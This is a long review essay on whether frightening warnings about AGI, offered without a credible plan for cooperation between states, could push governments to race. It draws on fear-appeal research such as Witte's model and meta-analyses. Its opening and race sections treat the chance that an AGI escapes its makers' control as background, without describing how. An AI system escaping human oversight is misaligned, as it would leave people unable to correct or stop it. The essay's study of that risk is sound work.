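# Fear Appeals, Perceived Efficacy and Defensive Responses to Warnings about AGI

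## The question and the argument behind it

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies have warned governments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They fear it could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Researchers in psychology and communication have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. Much of their work suggests that these messages work badly on people who see no effective way to respond to the danger. Such people may calm themselves down without doing anything about it. Whether governments react similarly is an open question. It matters because a government can respond to a warning about AGI by hurrying to build AGI first, which is worse than ignoring the warning.

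A science adviser might tell a prime minister that several companies may build AGI within a few years, that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, and that a failure would ruin every country, including the one that built it. The adviser could stop there, or could go on to describe an agreement under which the leading states would cap the computing power used to train the largest systems, inspectors would visit the data centres, and each side could see whether the other was keeping its word.

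Public warnings have more or less taken both forms. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement names a danger and calls for attention to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2025 call by the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. This call proposes a remedy but doesn't specify how governments would check on one another. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an article in TIME magazine, is closer to the adviser's longer briefing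 because it describes the danger and then proposes a treaty between states.

### The terms

A *fear appeal* is a message that stresses a severe and likely harm so that its audience will adopt a recommended response. For example, a town council might send every home near the river a leaflet with a picture of a ruined kitchen on the front and advice about flood boards (panels that slot across a doorway) on the back.

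The leaflet's effect depends on four judgements by its reader, all listed in ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a reference page from a US consortium of universities. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from a damp carpet to the loss of the whole ground floor. *Susceptibility* is how likely the harm is to happen to this particular reader, which is lower if she lives on the hill. Together they make up *perceived threat*. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended response would avert the harm, in this case that boards keep water out. *Self-efficacy* is the reader's belief that she can carry out the response, which here means affording the boards and getting them into place at two in the morning.

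Perceived threat is a judgement, and a person can make it without feeling fear. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), which presents a questionnaire on how threatening people find AI, treats fear as a response to a threat that seems high when the chance of coping with it seems low. Someone who sees a serious threat and a good way of meeting it may accept the message and act on it.

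Flood boards protect one house. If the whole street would have to raise the river bank, the householder needs *collective efficacy*, the belief that a group can carry out a response together and that the response will work. AGI looks more like the river bank. Roussel and colleagues call the loss of control over an advanced AI a public cost, because it threatens both the developer and its rival, and one country's restraint does not protect it from another country's accident. The collective response considered here is a *cooperative path*, a set of mutual limits on AGI development that states could adopt and check.

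A *defensive response* reduces the fear without reducing the harm. For example, the householder puts the leaflet in a drawer, decides that forecasters always exaggerate, or tells her neighbour that the council only wants to protect itself from lawsuits. A message *backfires* when it moves people away from the response it recommends. The leaflet backfires if the people who received it buy fewer boards than they would have without it, but not merely if sales are lower than the council had hoped.

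In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A route planner finds the way across a city better than most drivers but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could also do the driver's accounts, argue her court case and write the next route planner. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI, may follow soon afterwards. Many warnings, and much of the writing about a race, concern superintelligence, but the difference seldom matters to the question of how governments react.

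*Self-help* is a state's reliance on its own means for security because no higher authority protects it, much as a farm two hours from the nearest fire station keeps its own pump. A side effect of self-help is what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another. Similarly, a householder on the riverside street who builds a private flood wall sends the water next door, and the neighbour then builds a higher one.

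*Racing* means speeding up one's own AGI development to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one, while giving up some safety. Two newspapers race in a similar way when each cuts its fact-checking to print the same story first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use "AGI Racing" a little differently, for the view, which they reject, that such acceleration is in the interest of powerful nations. Racing reduces safety because precautions take time. Roussel and colleagues model safety as a tax on capability, since testing a system or releasing it in stages lowers the risk but slows the developer down.

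Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the rival might win, the race might start a war, and the winner might lose control of the AGI. Only the loss of control is new to arms races. It also makes racing an odd response to the adviser's briefing, because the prime minister has just heard that AGI might escape its makers' control, and by racing she gives them less time to prevent that.

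### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument that a warning could produce this reply runs as follows.

1. People who feel threatened and see no effective remedy defend themselves against their fear.
2. Warnings about AGI raise perceived threat more than they raise the belief that cooperation between states can work.
3. Governments react to threats enough like people for the same pattern to hold of them.
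4. A government's defensive reaction is to rely on itself and race.

The conclusion is that warnings about AGI without a credible cooperative path feed the race.

The claim that a warning "feeds" racing depends on what the warning is compared with. If the comparison is with silence, the claim means that the adviser who described only the danger would have done better to say nothing. If it is with the longer briefing, which included a checkable agreement, the claim means only that the adviser's warning led to more racing than the longer briefing would have. The comparison with silence needs much stronger evidence, and people who worry about frightening governments do not always say which comparison they mean.

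The claim about frightened people comes from health communication. Its best-known form is the extended parallel process model (EPPM), which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In ORAU's summary, people who know how to reduce a risk take the appropriate steps, while people who can do nothing about it distance themselves from it or deny it. Several writers have said something similar about AI and the general public. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, from a group that campaigns for an international pause in AI development, describes people who laugh the subject off or decide that the scientists belong to a cult or are trying to raise money for the industry. Those who take it seriously can feel powerless, so the page ends with actions readers can take, such as writing a letter or going to a protest. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a forum post, adds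 that if talk of doom makes people feel that nothing can help, public pressure weakens and governments oversee AI less.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also hold that warnings of extinction make people minimise, avoid or reject the message. But they attribute this reaction mainly to a dread of death, whereas the argument depends on it coming from the lack of a remedy. A proposed treaty should help if the missing remedy is the problem, but it would not stop the warning from reminding people of death.

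A warning's effect on belief in cooperation is separate from its content. An adviser can include a complete treaty and still leave the prime minister certain that the other side would cheat. She has to believe both that mutual limits would keep AGI under control and that rival governments would adopt and keep to them, and she may well believe only the first. Roussel and colleagues describe a public debate that roughly fits this pattern. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Most critics of a ban, however, attack its feasibility. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a moratorium by one side would "hand an enormous advantage to China". For the premise to hold, warnings need only raise perceived threat more than they raise belief in cooperation,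 and they need not destroy hope.

*From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a paper on the study of fear in several disciplines, points out that the theories behind this pattern concern individuals. Applying the pattern to governments therefore requires a further assumption. It could hold because the leaders who make decisions are themselves frightened, or because cabinets and ministries behave the same way whatever their members feel. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this extension most directly for AI by applying Witte's model to lawmakers. It predicts "deferral, fragmentation, or rhetorical posturing" if policymakers see the risks of AI as severe but have little confidence in regulatory tools, their institutions or the agreement of experts.

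That prediction does not include racing, and neither does the psychological account, where the usual defences are denial and avoidance. Elsewhere, the essay mentions rivalry once, as one of several ways behaviour may shift when a danger seems extreme and it is unclear how to meet it. The claim that a frightened government races is therefore an addition to the theory, and the people who have argued for something like it have mostly done so on other grounds.

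### Who has argued it

James Miller came close to the conclusion in a passage from his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), which he later quoted in the online discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He wrote that rival nations might race towards an extremely capable AI even if they understood that haste could destroy the world and desperately wanted an agreement. These nations know the danger and have no remedy, but they are driven by the prize, because the first country to build an obedient system would control everything. Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe the same predicament more formally in *The Manhattan Trap*. Each of two states would rather cooperate, but if one races, the other does better by racing too. Neither Miller nor Katzke and Futerman discuss managing fear.

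Other writers consider whom a warning leads a government to fear. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, wrote his dissertation on why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity, with AI as one of three cases. According to its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the great powers put national security first when their fear of "the Other" outweighs their fear of the common threat. Gideon Futerman applied this to AGI in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Futerman argued that once a state thinks supremacy in AGI is essential to its survival, it will race even if it has no real competitor. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,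 makes an arms race more likely by stressing hostility towards China in his own warning about AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article, concludes more generally that governments find it easier to sustain cooperative responses when they manage AI as a risk than when they identify it as a threat.

Sears's definition of a failed warning, which Futerman quotes, requires the speaker to describe a threat to humanity and to offer "hope for survival by taking extraordinary action". Every failed warning in Sears's study therefore came with some remedy, so a missing remedy cannot be the whole reason warnings fail. Sears attributes the failures to rivalry between the great powers.

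None of these writers puts all four premises together. The essay on lawmakers covers the psychology and predicts delay, while Miller covers the race without the psychology. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, expects warned governments to build AI for their militaries because the warnings persuade them of its power. The full argument is a synthesis, and support for one part does not necessarily support the rest.

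Each premise can fail on its own. People who see no remedy might do less than the warner hoped without becoming defensive. A warning about AGI might strengthen belief in cooperation as well as the sense of threat, since a danger that would ruin both sides gives the rival a reason to stop too. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, pausing is in each state's own interest once both consider losing control bad enough. Governments also have analysts, procedures and political opponents, any of which might keep a leader's fear from becoming national policy. Or a government might respond defensively as people often do, by disbelieving the warning. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and add that this complacency, though bad for safety, may make a preventive war less likely.

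The conclusion could also be true if one of the premises is false. For example, a government might hear the warning, feel no fear, and race because its analysts had calculated that a rival would.

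## How threat and efficacy shape the reaction to a warning

The idea that people defend themselves against fear when they see no remedy goes back to an experiment on dental hygiene. Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, recorded three versions of a fifteen-minute lecture and played them to high-school students in Connecticut. All three gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on dental care. The strongest version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate one described these dangers more factually, and the mildest hardly mentioned them. The students learned the facts equally well from all three, but the mildest version changed their dental habits most, and the strongest produced no significant change. A week later the students heard arguments against the lecture, and those who had heard the mildest version were least persuaded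 by them.

Janis and Feshbach concluded that the strong lecture had made students tense, that the advice had not relieved this tension, and that people in this state want to ignore the threat or play it down. The strong lecture had less effect than they had hoped, but the students' habits got no worse. Every version of the lecture gave the same advice, so the experiment didn't test a warning without advice, but it suggests that advice that is enough for a mild warning can be too little for a frightening one.

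Janis and others went on to treat fear as a drive, like thirst. *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (Shen and Dillard, 2014) explains that, on this account, people learn whatever response relieves the fear. The householder follows the advice about flood boards if it calms her, but if it doesn't, putting the leaflet in a drawer may calm her instead. Researchers therefore expected a moderate amount of fear to persuade best.

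Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied how frightening a message about tetanus was, and whether it gave general advice or a specific plan for getting an injection. More frightening messages improved people's attitudes to the injection and strengthened their intention to have one, but didn't make them more likely to get it. People given a specific plan were significantly more likely to get the injection, although people needed some level of arousal before they acted at all.

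In 1970 Leventhal proposed that a warning sets off both danger control, in which people try to reduce the danger, and fear control, in which they try to reduce their fear. The two processes can happen at the same time and can interfere with each other.

R. W. Rogers concentrated on thinking and largely left out feeling. In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), Rogers divided a fear appeal into three parts, which correspond to severity, susceptibility and response efficacy. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) added self-efficacy, the last of the four judgements that the flood leaflet calls for. Maddux and Rogers tested the four together on 153 undergraduate smokers, who read invented essays that differed in how they described the danger of smoking, the benefit of stopping and a smoker's ability to stop.

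In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) combined Rogers's four judgements with Leventhal's two processes to form the EPPM. She wanted to explain why some frightening messages become more persuasive as they get stronger, while others fail or backfire. In her account, people accept a message because of what they think about the threat and the remedy, and reject it because of their fear. Researchers still use the model, recently in *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging*, a study of warnings about long-lasting industrial chemicals.

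### Two judgements and three reactions

People who receive a warning first judge the threat. In the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, Worthington imagines a student in Florida and one in Alaska reading the same message about falls on icy pavements. Both may agree that such falls are serious, but the student in Florida loses interest because her campus has no ice.

Witte calls this outcome "no response", and it can happen even when a good remedy is available. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office urged about 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, and radon problems were fairly easy to fix. Yet few people responded, because most assumed that their own homes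 had less radon than average and underestimated the harm it does. People who thought their homes had a serious problem were more inclined to test.

If the threat looks serious, the person then judges whether the remedy would work and whether she could carry it out. She weighs her confidence in it against the size of the threat, so the same confidence may be enough for one flood forecast and too little for a worse one. When perceived efficacy outweighs perceived threat, she controls the danger, for example by buying flood boards, but when the threat outweighs efficacy, she controls her fear instead. Perceived threat determines how strongly she reacts, and perceived efficacy determines whether she responds to the danger or to her fear.

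Witte holds that the two reactions, calming oneself and dealing with the danger, displace each other. A man who is denying that he could catch HIV, for example, is not asking his partner to use a condom. This matters for the argument about AGI because people's defences would do little harm if they could calm themselves and deal with the danger at the same time.

### The point where threat overtakes efficacy

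The *critical point*, in Witte's terms, is where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Suppose the householder rates threat and efficacy from 1 to 7. She gives the boards 5 for keeping water out and herself 3 for getting them into place at night, so her perceived efficacy averages 4. Over the autumn the council sends her a series of leaflets, each with a worse forecast and the same advice.

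| Perceived threat | Efficacy minus threat | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | None. She throws the leaflet away. |
| 2 | +2 | Mild danger control. She looks up the price of boards. |
| 3 | +1 | Stronger danger control. She orders them. |
| 4 | 0 | The critical point. |
| 5 | −1 | Fear control. She stops opening the council's letters. |
| 6 | −2 | Stronger fear control. She tells the neighbours that the forecasts are nonsense. |
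| 7 | −3 | The strongest fear control. She will not hear the river mentioned. |

The numbers are illustrative, and the model doesn't specify the level of threat below which people ignore a warning. But the reversal in the table comes from Witte's model. The householder orders boards at a threat of 3 and stops reading at 5, though her opinion of the boards has not changed. If her efficacy were 7, threat would never exceed it, and each worse forecast would make her do more. If it were 1, she would become defensive almost as soon as she took the threat seriously.

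In one of Witte's examples, a person answers four questions about the threat of AIDS and four about the efficacy of condoms, each on a seven-point scale. The threat answers total 22 and the efficacy answers total 7. Subtracting threat from efficacy gives −15, which predicts fear control. With the same threat score and an efficacy score of 23, the difference is +1, which predicts danger control. A badly frightened person can therefore still act if she has enough faith in the remedy.

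A warning without a remedy therefore need not do harm. A leaflet that raises the householder's perceived threat from 1 to 3 leads her to order the boards, even if it doesn't make her more confident in them. The same rise would push a neighbour who starts at 4 into fear control. A minister who thinks of AGI as science fiction is like the householder at 1, and a frightening briefing could prompt her to act. A minister who already expects a catastrophe would need a remedy she trusts almost completely. Human extinction is about as severe as a harm can be, so anyone who also thinks it likely will have a threat score near the top of the scale, and a weaker belief in the remedy would not outweigh it.

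### A warning that leaves out the remedy

Witte writes that when a message contains nothing about efficacy, people rely on past experience and prior beliefs. Later in the same chapter, she writes that people who learn of a threat but hear nothing about how to avert it are more likely to control their fear. Both statements can be true if most people know of no remedy for the hazard. Witte counts people who have never thought about a remedy among those who feel helpless.

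Nobody has experience of an agreement to limit AGI, so a prime minister who hears only about the danger will have to judge cooperation from other experience. If she once worked on a missile treaty with inspections, she may think of a similar remedy for AGI without her adviser's help. If she has spent years watching climate talks stall, she may assume that the other side would cheat. The same warning, if it proposes no remedy, could then produce danger control in one leader and fear control in another. An experiment on such warnings would have to measure participants' beliefs about cooperation before they read them.

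Witte also suggested which hazards are likely to leave people feeling helpless. She used the psychologist Paul Slovic's map of public attitudes to risk, which sorts hazards by how much people dread them and how unfamiliar they seem. Witte took dread as a rough stand-in for perceived threat, and unfamiliarity as a sign of low perceived efficacy. Fallout from nuclear weapons, radioactive waste, reactor accidents and DNA technology ranked high in threat and low in efficacy. Flying and handguns also ranked high in threat, but people know these dangers and feel they can take precautions.

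AGI is not on the map, but it shares the features that determine fallout's position there: it is new, hard to observe and potentially catastrophic. The comparison is loose because Witte inferred low efficacy from unfamiliarity without asking people whether they thought anything could protect them. She acknowledged that the two maps do not match perfectly.

A French opinion poll in the same chapter suggests that the public is not simply helpless. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, European governments tended to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Pollsters asked people living near two French nuclear sites what they wanted to know. Only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Another 43% asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity. Witte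 takes this as a sign that people wanted more control and that the governments had mistakenly addressed the risk instead of the protection. Doubts about the protection seem to have made people look for something better rather than avoid the subject, although the poll recorded only what they said they wanted to know.

### Telling a defence from a disagreement

Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, distinguish three defensive responses. In *defensive avoidance*, people ignore the message or keep it out of their minds. In *denial*, they refuse to believe that the threat is real. In *reactance*, they reject the message because they think someone is trying to manipulate them. Witte's earlier chapter also includes *minimisation*, in which people call the message exaggerated. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach had already described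 inattention, aggression towards the speaker and avoidance in 1953.

A prime minister could show each of these defensive responses after a briefing on AGI. She might cancel the next briefing, or decide that nobody will ever build such a system. She might discount some of the warning because she believes scientists always overstate their case, or conclude that the adviser who briefed her is working for companies that want regulations to keep out their competitors.

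All of these reactions could also be sensible. A hydrologist who has studied forty years of river levels may think the council's forecast is too high because of the evidence. His neighbour may say the same thing, but he is in denial if he disbelieves the forecast because it frightens him and he sees no way out.

One way to tell them apart is to show both men that flood boards work. This isn't evidence about how high the river will rise, so it shouldn't change the hydrologist's opinion. But if the EPPM is right, it should make the neighbour more willing to believe the forecast. The equivalent test for AGI would be to give sceptical officials a convincing plan for an agreement and see whether they then rate the danger higher.

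Researchers do not always distinguish defensiveness from reasoned disagreement. *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, a study of 16 focus groups in the United States, counted arguing against a warning as reactance, and so as a way of controlling fear. By that rule, a participant who pointed out a real mistake on the label would be counted as defensive. A researcher who coded officials' reactions to AI warnings this way would count all disagreement as defensiveness.

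People can also reject the recommended response because they prefer another one. If the householder ignores the council's advice about boards and moves to a house on the hill, she has dealt with the danger, but a study that counted only sales of boards would record a failure. Witte classes angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as reactance, but protesting may be their best means of getting the reactor closed. Similarly, a government that refuses a treaty and races to build AGI may be defending itself against fear, or it may believe that getting it first is the safest course.

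### Where the theory is weak

The critical point is hard to locate in practice. A 5 on a threat scale may not equal a 5 on an efficacy scale, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. Witte tried to solve this by converting each person's totals into standard scores, which measure how far someone is above or below the sample average. His formula subtracts the standard score for threat from the one for efficacy and puts anyone with a positive result in danger control. Later work also divides people at zero. For example, *Response to self-care practice messages among patients with diabetes mellitus*, a hospital study in Ethiopia, puts everyone who scores zero or below in fear control.

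The conversion to standard scores makes the scales comparable, but it also sets each scale's average to zero in every sample, so the difference between the scores averages zero too. The formula will therefore usually put about half of any audience in danger control and half in fear control, even if everyone in the audience feels helpless. In Witte's two studies, the groups numbered 20 and 19 in the first and 78 and 67 in the second. Someone about to warn a government would want to know whether a warning has pushed the audience as a whole past the critical point, but the formula can only show who in the audience is more likely to be defensive than the rest.

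Witte's two studies give the formula modest support. Students read a message about preventing AIDS, and she compared those with positive scores to those with negative scores. Among 40 students, the positive group had better attitudes to condoms and showed less avoidance. In the larger study, of 146 students, only the difference in attitudes was statistically reliable. The groups hardly differed in intention to use condoms, and they did not differ reliably on any of the three measures of defensiveness. Even the difference in attitudes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attitude questions included whether condoms are effective, and Witte had used much the same belief to divide the students.

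In the larger study, the danger control group was slightly more inclined to minimise the message by calling it exaggerated, the opposite of what was predicted. Witte suggested that people who already protect themselves may see no need for another warning. She described both studies as preliminary and noted that avoidance is hard to measure with a questionnaire, since people who are defensively avoiding a threat will not know that they are doing it.

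Studies of fear appeals often don't measure whether people felt afraid. Chamberlain (2015), in a doctoral thesis on threatening messages, found that researchers had long assumed, on little evidence, that such messages always arouse fear. Shen and Dillard cite a study of public service announcements about HIV and AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals frightened people. Most of the announcements also changed other emotions. If a warning about AGI makes a minister angry or curious instead of afraid, a theory of fear is little help in predicting what she will do next.

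Even studies that measure fear usually do so once, after the message has ended, so they are a poor test of a theory about whether fear subsides after it rises. Two people may report the same peak of fear although one has since calmed down. Shen and Dillard reanalysed an experiment in which people reported their fear before a message about influenza, after its section on the threat, and after its section on vaccination. People whose fear rose and then fell had better attitudes to the vaccine, which supports the old idea that relief persuades. However, a higher peak of fear also went with a stronger intention to get vaccinated, whether or not the fear followed this pattern. When the researchers split the sample, the rise and fall predicted attitudes only among people who were afraid of needles.

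Popova reviewed the extended parallel process model (EPPM) in 2012 and found that a few of its twelve propositions had never been explicitly tested and none had unequivocal support. Researchers had also defined some of the model's concepts inconsistently. Popova questioned how the model handles time and thresholds, and whether it adequately accounts for the audience's state before the message arrives.

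An experiment in Namibia, which Ferrara and colleagues describe, shows why it matters how frightened an audience already is. About one in six Namibian adults was living with HIV. Muthuswamy, Levine and Weber (2009) randomly assigned 434 students at the University of Namibia to six groups. Four groups read messages that combined a strong or weak threat with strong or weak efficacy, one read only about how to use condoms and how well they work, and one read nothing. Most students, including those who read nothing, reported being terrified of AIDS. The strong threat neither frightened them further nor backfired.

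Ferrara and colleagues consider this result consistent with the EPPM, because the students' fear was already so high. That interpretation seems generous to the model. Witte advises communicators to stop mentioning the threat to people who are already too frightened and to concentrate on the remedy, but the students who read only about condoms did little better than those who read nothing. Perhaps the message was too weak. Students who had more confidence in condoms did use them more often, though this doesn't show that confidence was the cause. The experimenters wondered what a stronger message could contain and still be accurate. A warning about AGI has the same difficulty, because an adviser cannot honestly promise that a treaty would hold.

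The EPPM's defenders have a good reply to studies in which frightening messages seem to do nothing. Ferrara and colleagues point out that earlier theories grouped together everyone who failed to follow the advice. Some of these people never cared about the message, while others cared a great deal and were busy controlling their fear. The two groups look the same from outside but need opposite messages. However, defenders can also use this reply to explain away almost any failure after the event. It supports the theory only when researchers have measured threat, efficacy and defensiveness separately and shown that the inactive people were afraid.

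Maloney, Lapinski and Witte (2011), in *Fear appeals and persuasion*, reviewed the research and concluded that the model had improved the understanding of how fear appeals work. A later study by a collaborator of the model's creator and two colleagues also supported it. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 college students twice about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results fitted all of the model's predictions about danger control. But rival theories also predict that people will act when they see a serious threat and a good remedy. The argument about AGI depends on the prediction about fear control, which is harder to test. According to *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, as few as six studies in nearly seventy years had varied threat and efficacy independently, randomly assigned people to the messages and then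 measured their behavior.

Reactions to a warning may also depend on the kind of harm. *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* (2022) tested the EPPM against a theory about how people cope with thoughts of death. The EPPM predicted reactions to threats of arrest or injury, but did less well with threats of death. Most warnings about AGI are about human extinction, so this result gives some support to the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that people turn away from such warnings more because they dread death than because they lack a remedy.

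Under a simpler account, the additive model, threat and efficacy each make a message more persuasive, and neither cancels the other. Quick, LaVoie and colleagues found partial support for this model in *Examining Mechanisms Underlying Fear-Control in the Extended Parallel Process Model*, using advertisements about hearing loss and a fictional virus. If the additive model is right, the householder in the table keeps doing more as the forecasts get worse, and there is no critical point. A warning about AGI that offered no remedy would then persuade governments less than one that did, but more than no warning at all.

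## Whether a warning without a remedy backfires

People who say that a frightening warning needs a remedy may be making either of two claims, which *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) calls the strong hypothesis and the weak hypothesis. Both concern messages without an *efficacy statement*, which is an assurance that the recommended response works or that the audience can carry it out. The strong hypothesis is that such a message backfires. The weak hypothesis is that it persuades people less than a message with an efficacy statement would, and perhaps not at all.

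Suppose that 20 of 100 riverside households would buy flood boards without any leaflet, and that 35 would buy them after a frightening leaflet that also explained how well the boards work. If the leaflet showed only a ruined kitchen, 25 households might buy boards, or still only 20, if the weak hypothesis is right, but fewer than 20 would if the strong hypothesis is right, which would make the leaflet worse than sending nothing.

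The argument that an adviser with no treaty to propose should keep quiet about AGI holds only if something close to the strong hypothesis is true.

### The average effect of a frightening message

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested both hypotheses in a meta-analysis, a statistical average of the results of many experiments. It covered 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, researchers gave some people a more frightening message than others, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. It is positive if the more frightening message moved people towards the recommended response and negative if the message backfired.

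The average *d* was 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 in 100 people who received the more frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50 if the message had no effect. Messages with an efficacy statement averaged 0.43 and messages without one averaged 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 0.13 to 0.29. Because the whole range is above zero, Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted the weak hypothesis and rejected the strong one. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, a member of the team, said there was "no data indicating that audiences will be worse off".

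Very frightening messages did not backfire on average either. In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (*d* = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). This counts against Janis and Feshbach's idea that strong fear persuades less than moderate fear. It is weaker evidence against Witte's critical point, because people would reach that point at different levels of threat depending on their confidence in the remedy, so an average could hide it.

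The same data are relevant to the view of Trippenbach and colleagues that people reject warnings of extinction because they dread death. Messages in 89 of the 248 samples used the word "death", and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable sign that this changed how well they worked. The only category in their analysis with an average effect below zero consisted of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan. Its average was −0.11, too close to zero to count as a backfire. Still, a government proud of its AI industry might be in a similar position when an adviser tells it that AGI could kill everyone and that it should slow down.

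The figure of 0.21 is weaker evidence about bare warnings than it seems. In many experiments the comparison group heard a milder warning, so the result doesn't show that a warning did better than no warning, only that more fear did better than less. Messages without an efficacy statement also usually recommended something. A parent who hears about car crashes and is told to use a child seat can guess that the seat would help, even if the message doesn't say so. Almost none of the messages in this research were as bare as a warning about AGI that recommends nothing.

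No one randomly assigned efficacy statements across the 248 samples, so the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways, such as by recommending an easier action. Only experiments that vary both threat and efficacy can rule this out.

### The dispute over behaviour

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, restricted their meta-analysis to experiments of that kind that also measured what people did, not only what they thought or intended. Six studies qualified. In them, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

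Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, set the results of the two meta-analyses side by side:

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Samples or studies | *d* with efficacy | *d* without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes | 110 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Intentions | 161 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Behaviour | 70 | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
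| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour | 6 | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |

The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions. Both found that frightening messages change behaviour when efficacy is high, and neither found a reliable effect on behaviour when efficacy is missing. Much of the evidence that warnings work without a remedy comes from attitudes and intentions, which people can report without acting on them.

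The rules for including studies explain most of the disagreement. Peters and colleagues compared people within the same experiment who read about the same danger and differed only in what else the researchers told them. This is the fairer test, but it left them with very few studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but their method can compare a reassuring message about tetanus with an unreassuring one about drunk driving.

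Brewer and colleagues take the table as support for the weak hypothesis and conclude that fear appeals without efficacy statements do not backfire. That conclusion is too strong for behaviour. The effect of −0.31 is as large as the benefit in the high-efficacy groups, and six studies are too few to show whether it was a real backfire or chance. A version of the same analysis with seven studies put the figure at −0.14, so a single experiment can change the estimate considerably. Research has neither shown nor ruled out that warnings without efficacy statements make people behave worse.

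Messages can also frighten people without changing their behaviour much. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments on road safety and found that threatening messages made people much more afraid. Yet in the larger meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, messages about driving had an average effect of 0.11, which they could not distinguish from zero.

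In 2018 Gerjo Kok, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and three others revived the dispute with the article *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*. They argued that a threatening message has no effect, or backfires, unless its audience has high efficacy. Their main example was the pictures of disease that many countries require on cigarette packets, which they thought did not help smokers quit.

Brewer and colleagues replied with their own trial, in which they had randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in two US cities to carry packets with either pictures of the harms of smoking or the older American warnings. Over four weeks, smokers with the pictures were more likely to forgo a cigarette, to try to quit, and to quit for a week or more. The pictures came without a helpline number or any other message about self-efficacy, yet they slightly raised smokers' confidence that they could quit. Brewer and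 colleagues attribute the effect to fear, disgust and sadness, and to repetition, since someone who smoked a packet a day would have seen the warning about 600 times.

This is good evidence that a warning can work without reassurance. But smokers already know that they can avoid the danger by quitting, and most have met somebody who has quit. Brewer and colleagues accept that cigarette packets may be a special case, and they agree with their opponents that the pictures would probably work better with a message about self-efficacy. Both sides expect small effects at best among people who have little confidence in the remedy, but they disagree about whether those effects can be harmful.

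### Experiments in which the warning did backfire

Smalec and Klingle (2000) urged people with bulimia to seek help, using messages that varied in how threatening and how encouraging they were. An encouraging message said, "It'll be easy, don't worry." A discouraging one said that admitting the problem to a stranger would probably be hard. The researchers later asked whether people had sought help because of the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that a stronger threat had an effect of 1.40 when the message was encouraging and −0.60 when it was discouraging.

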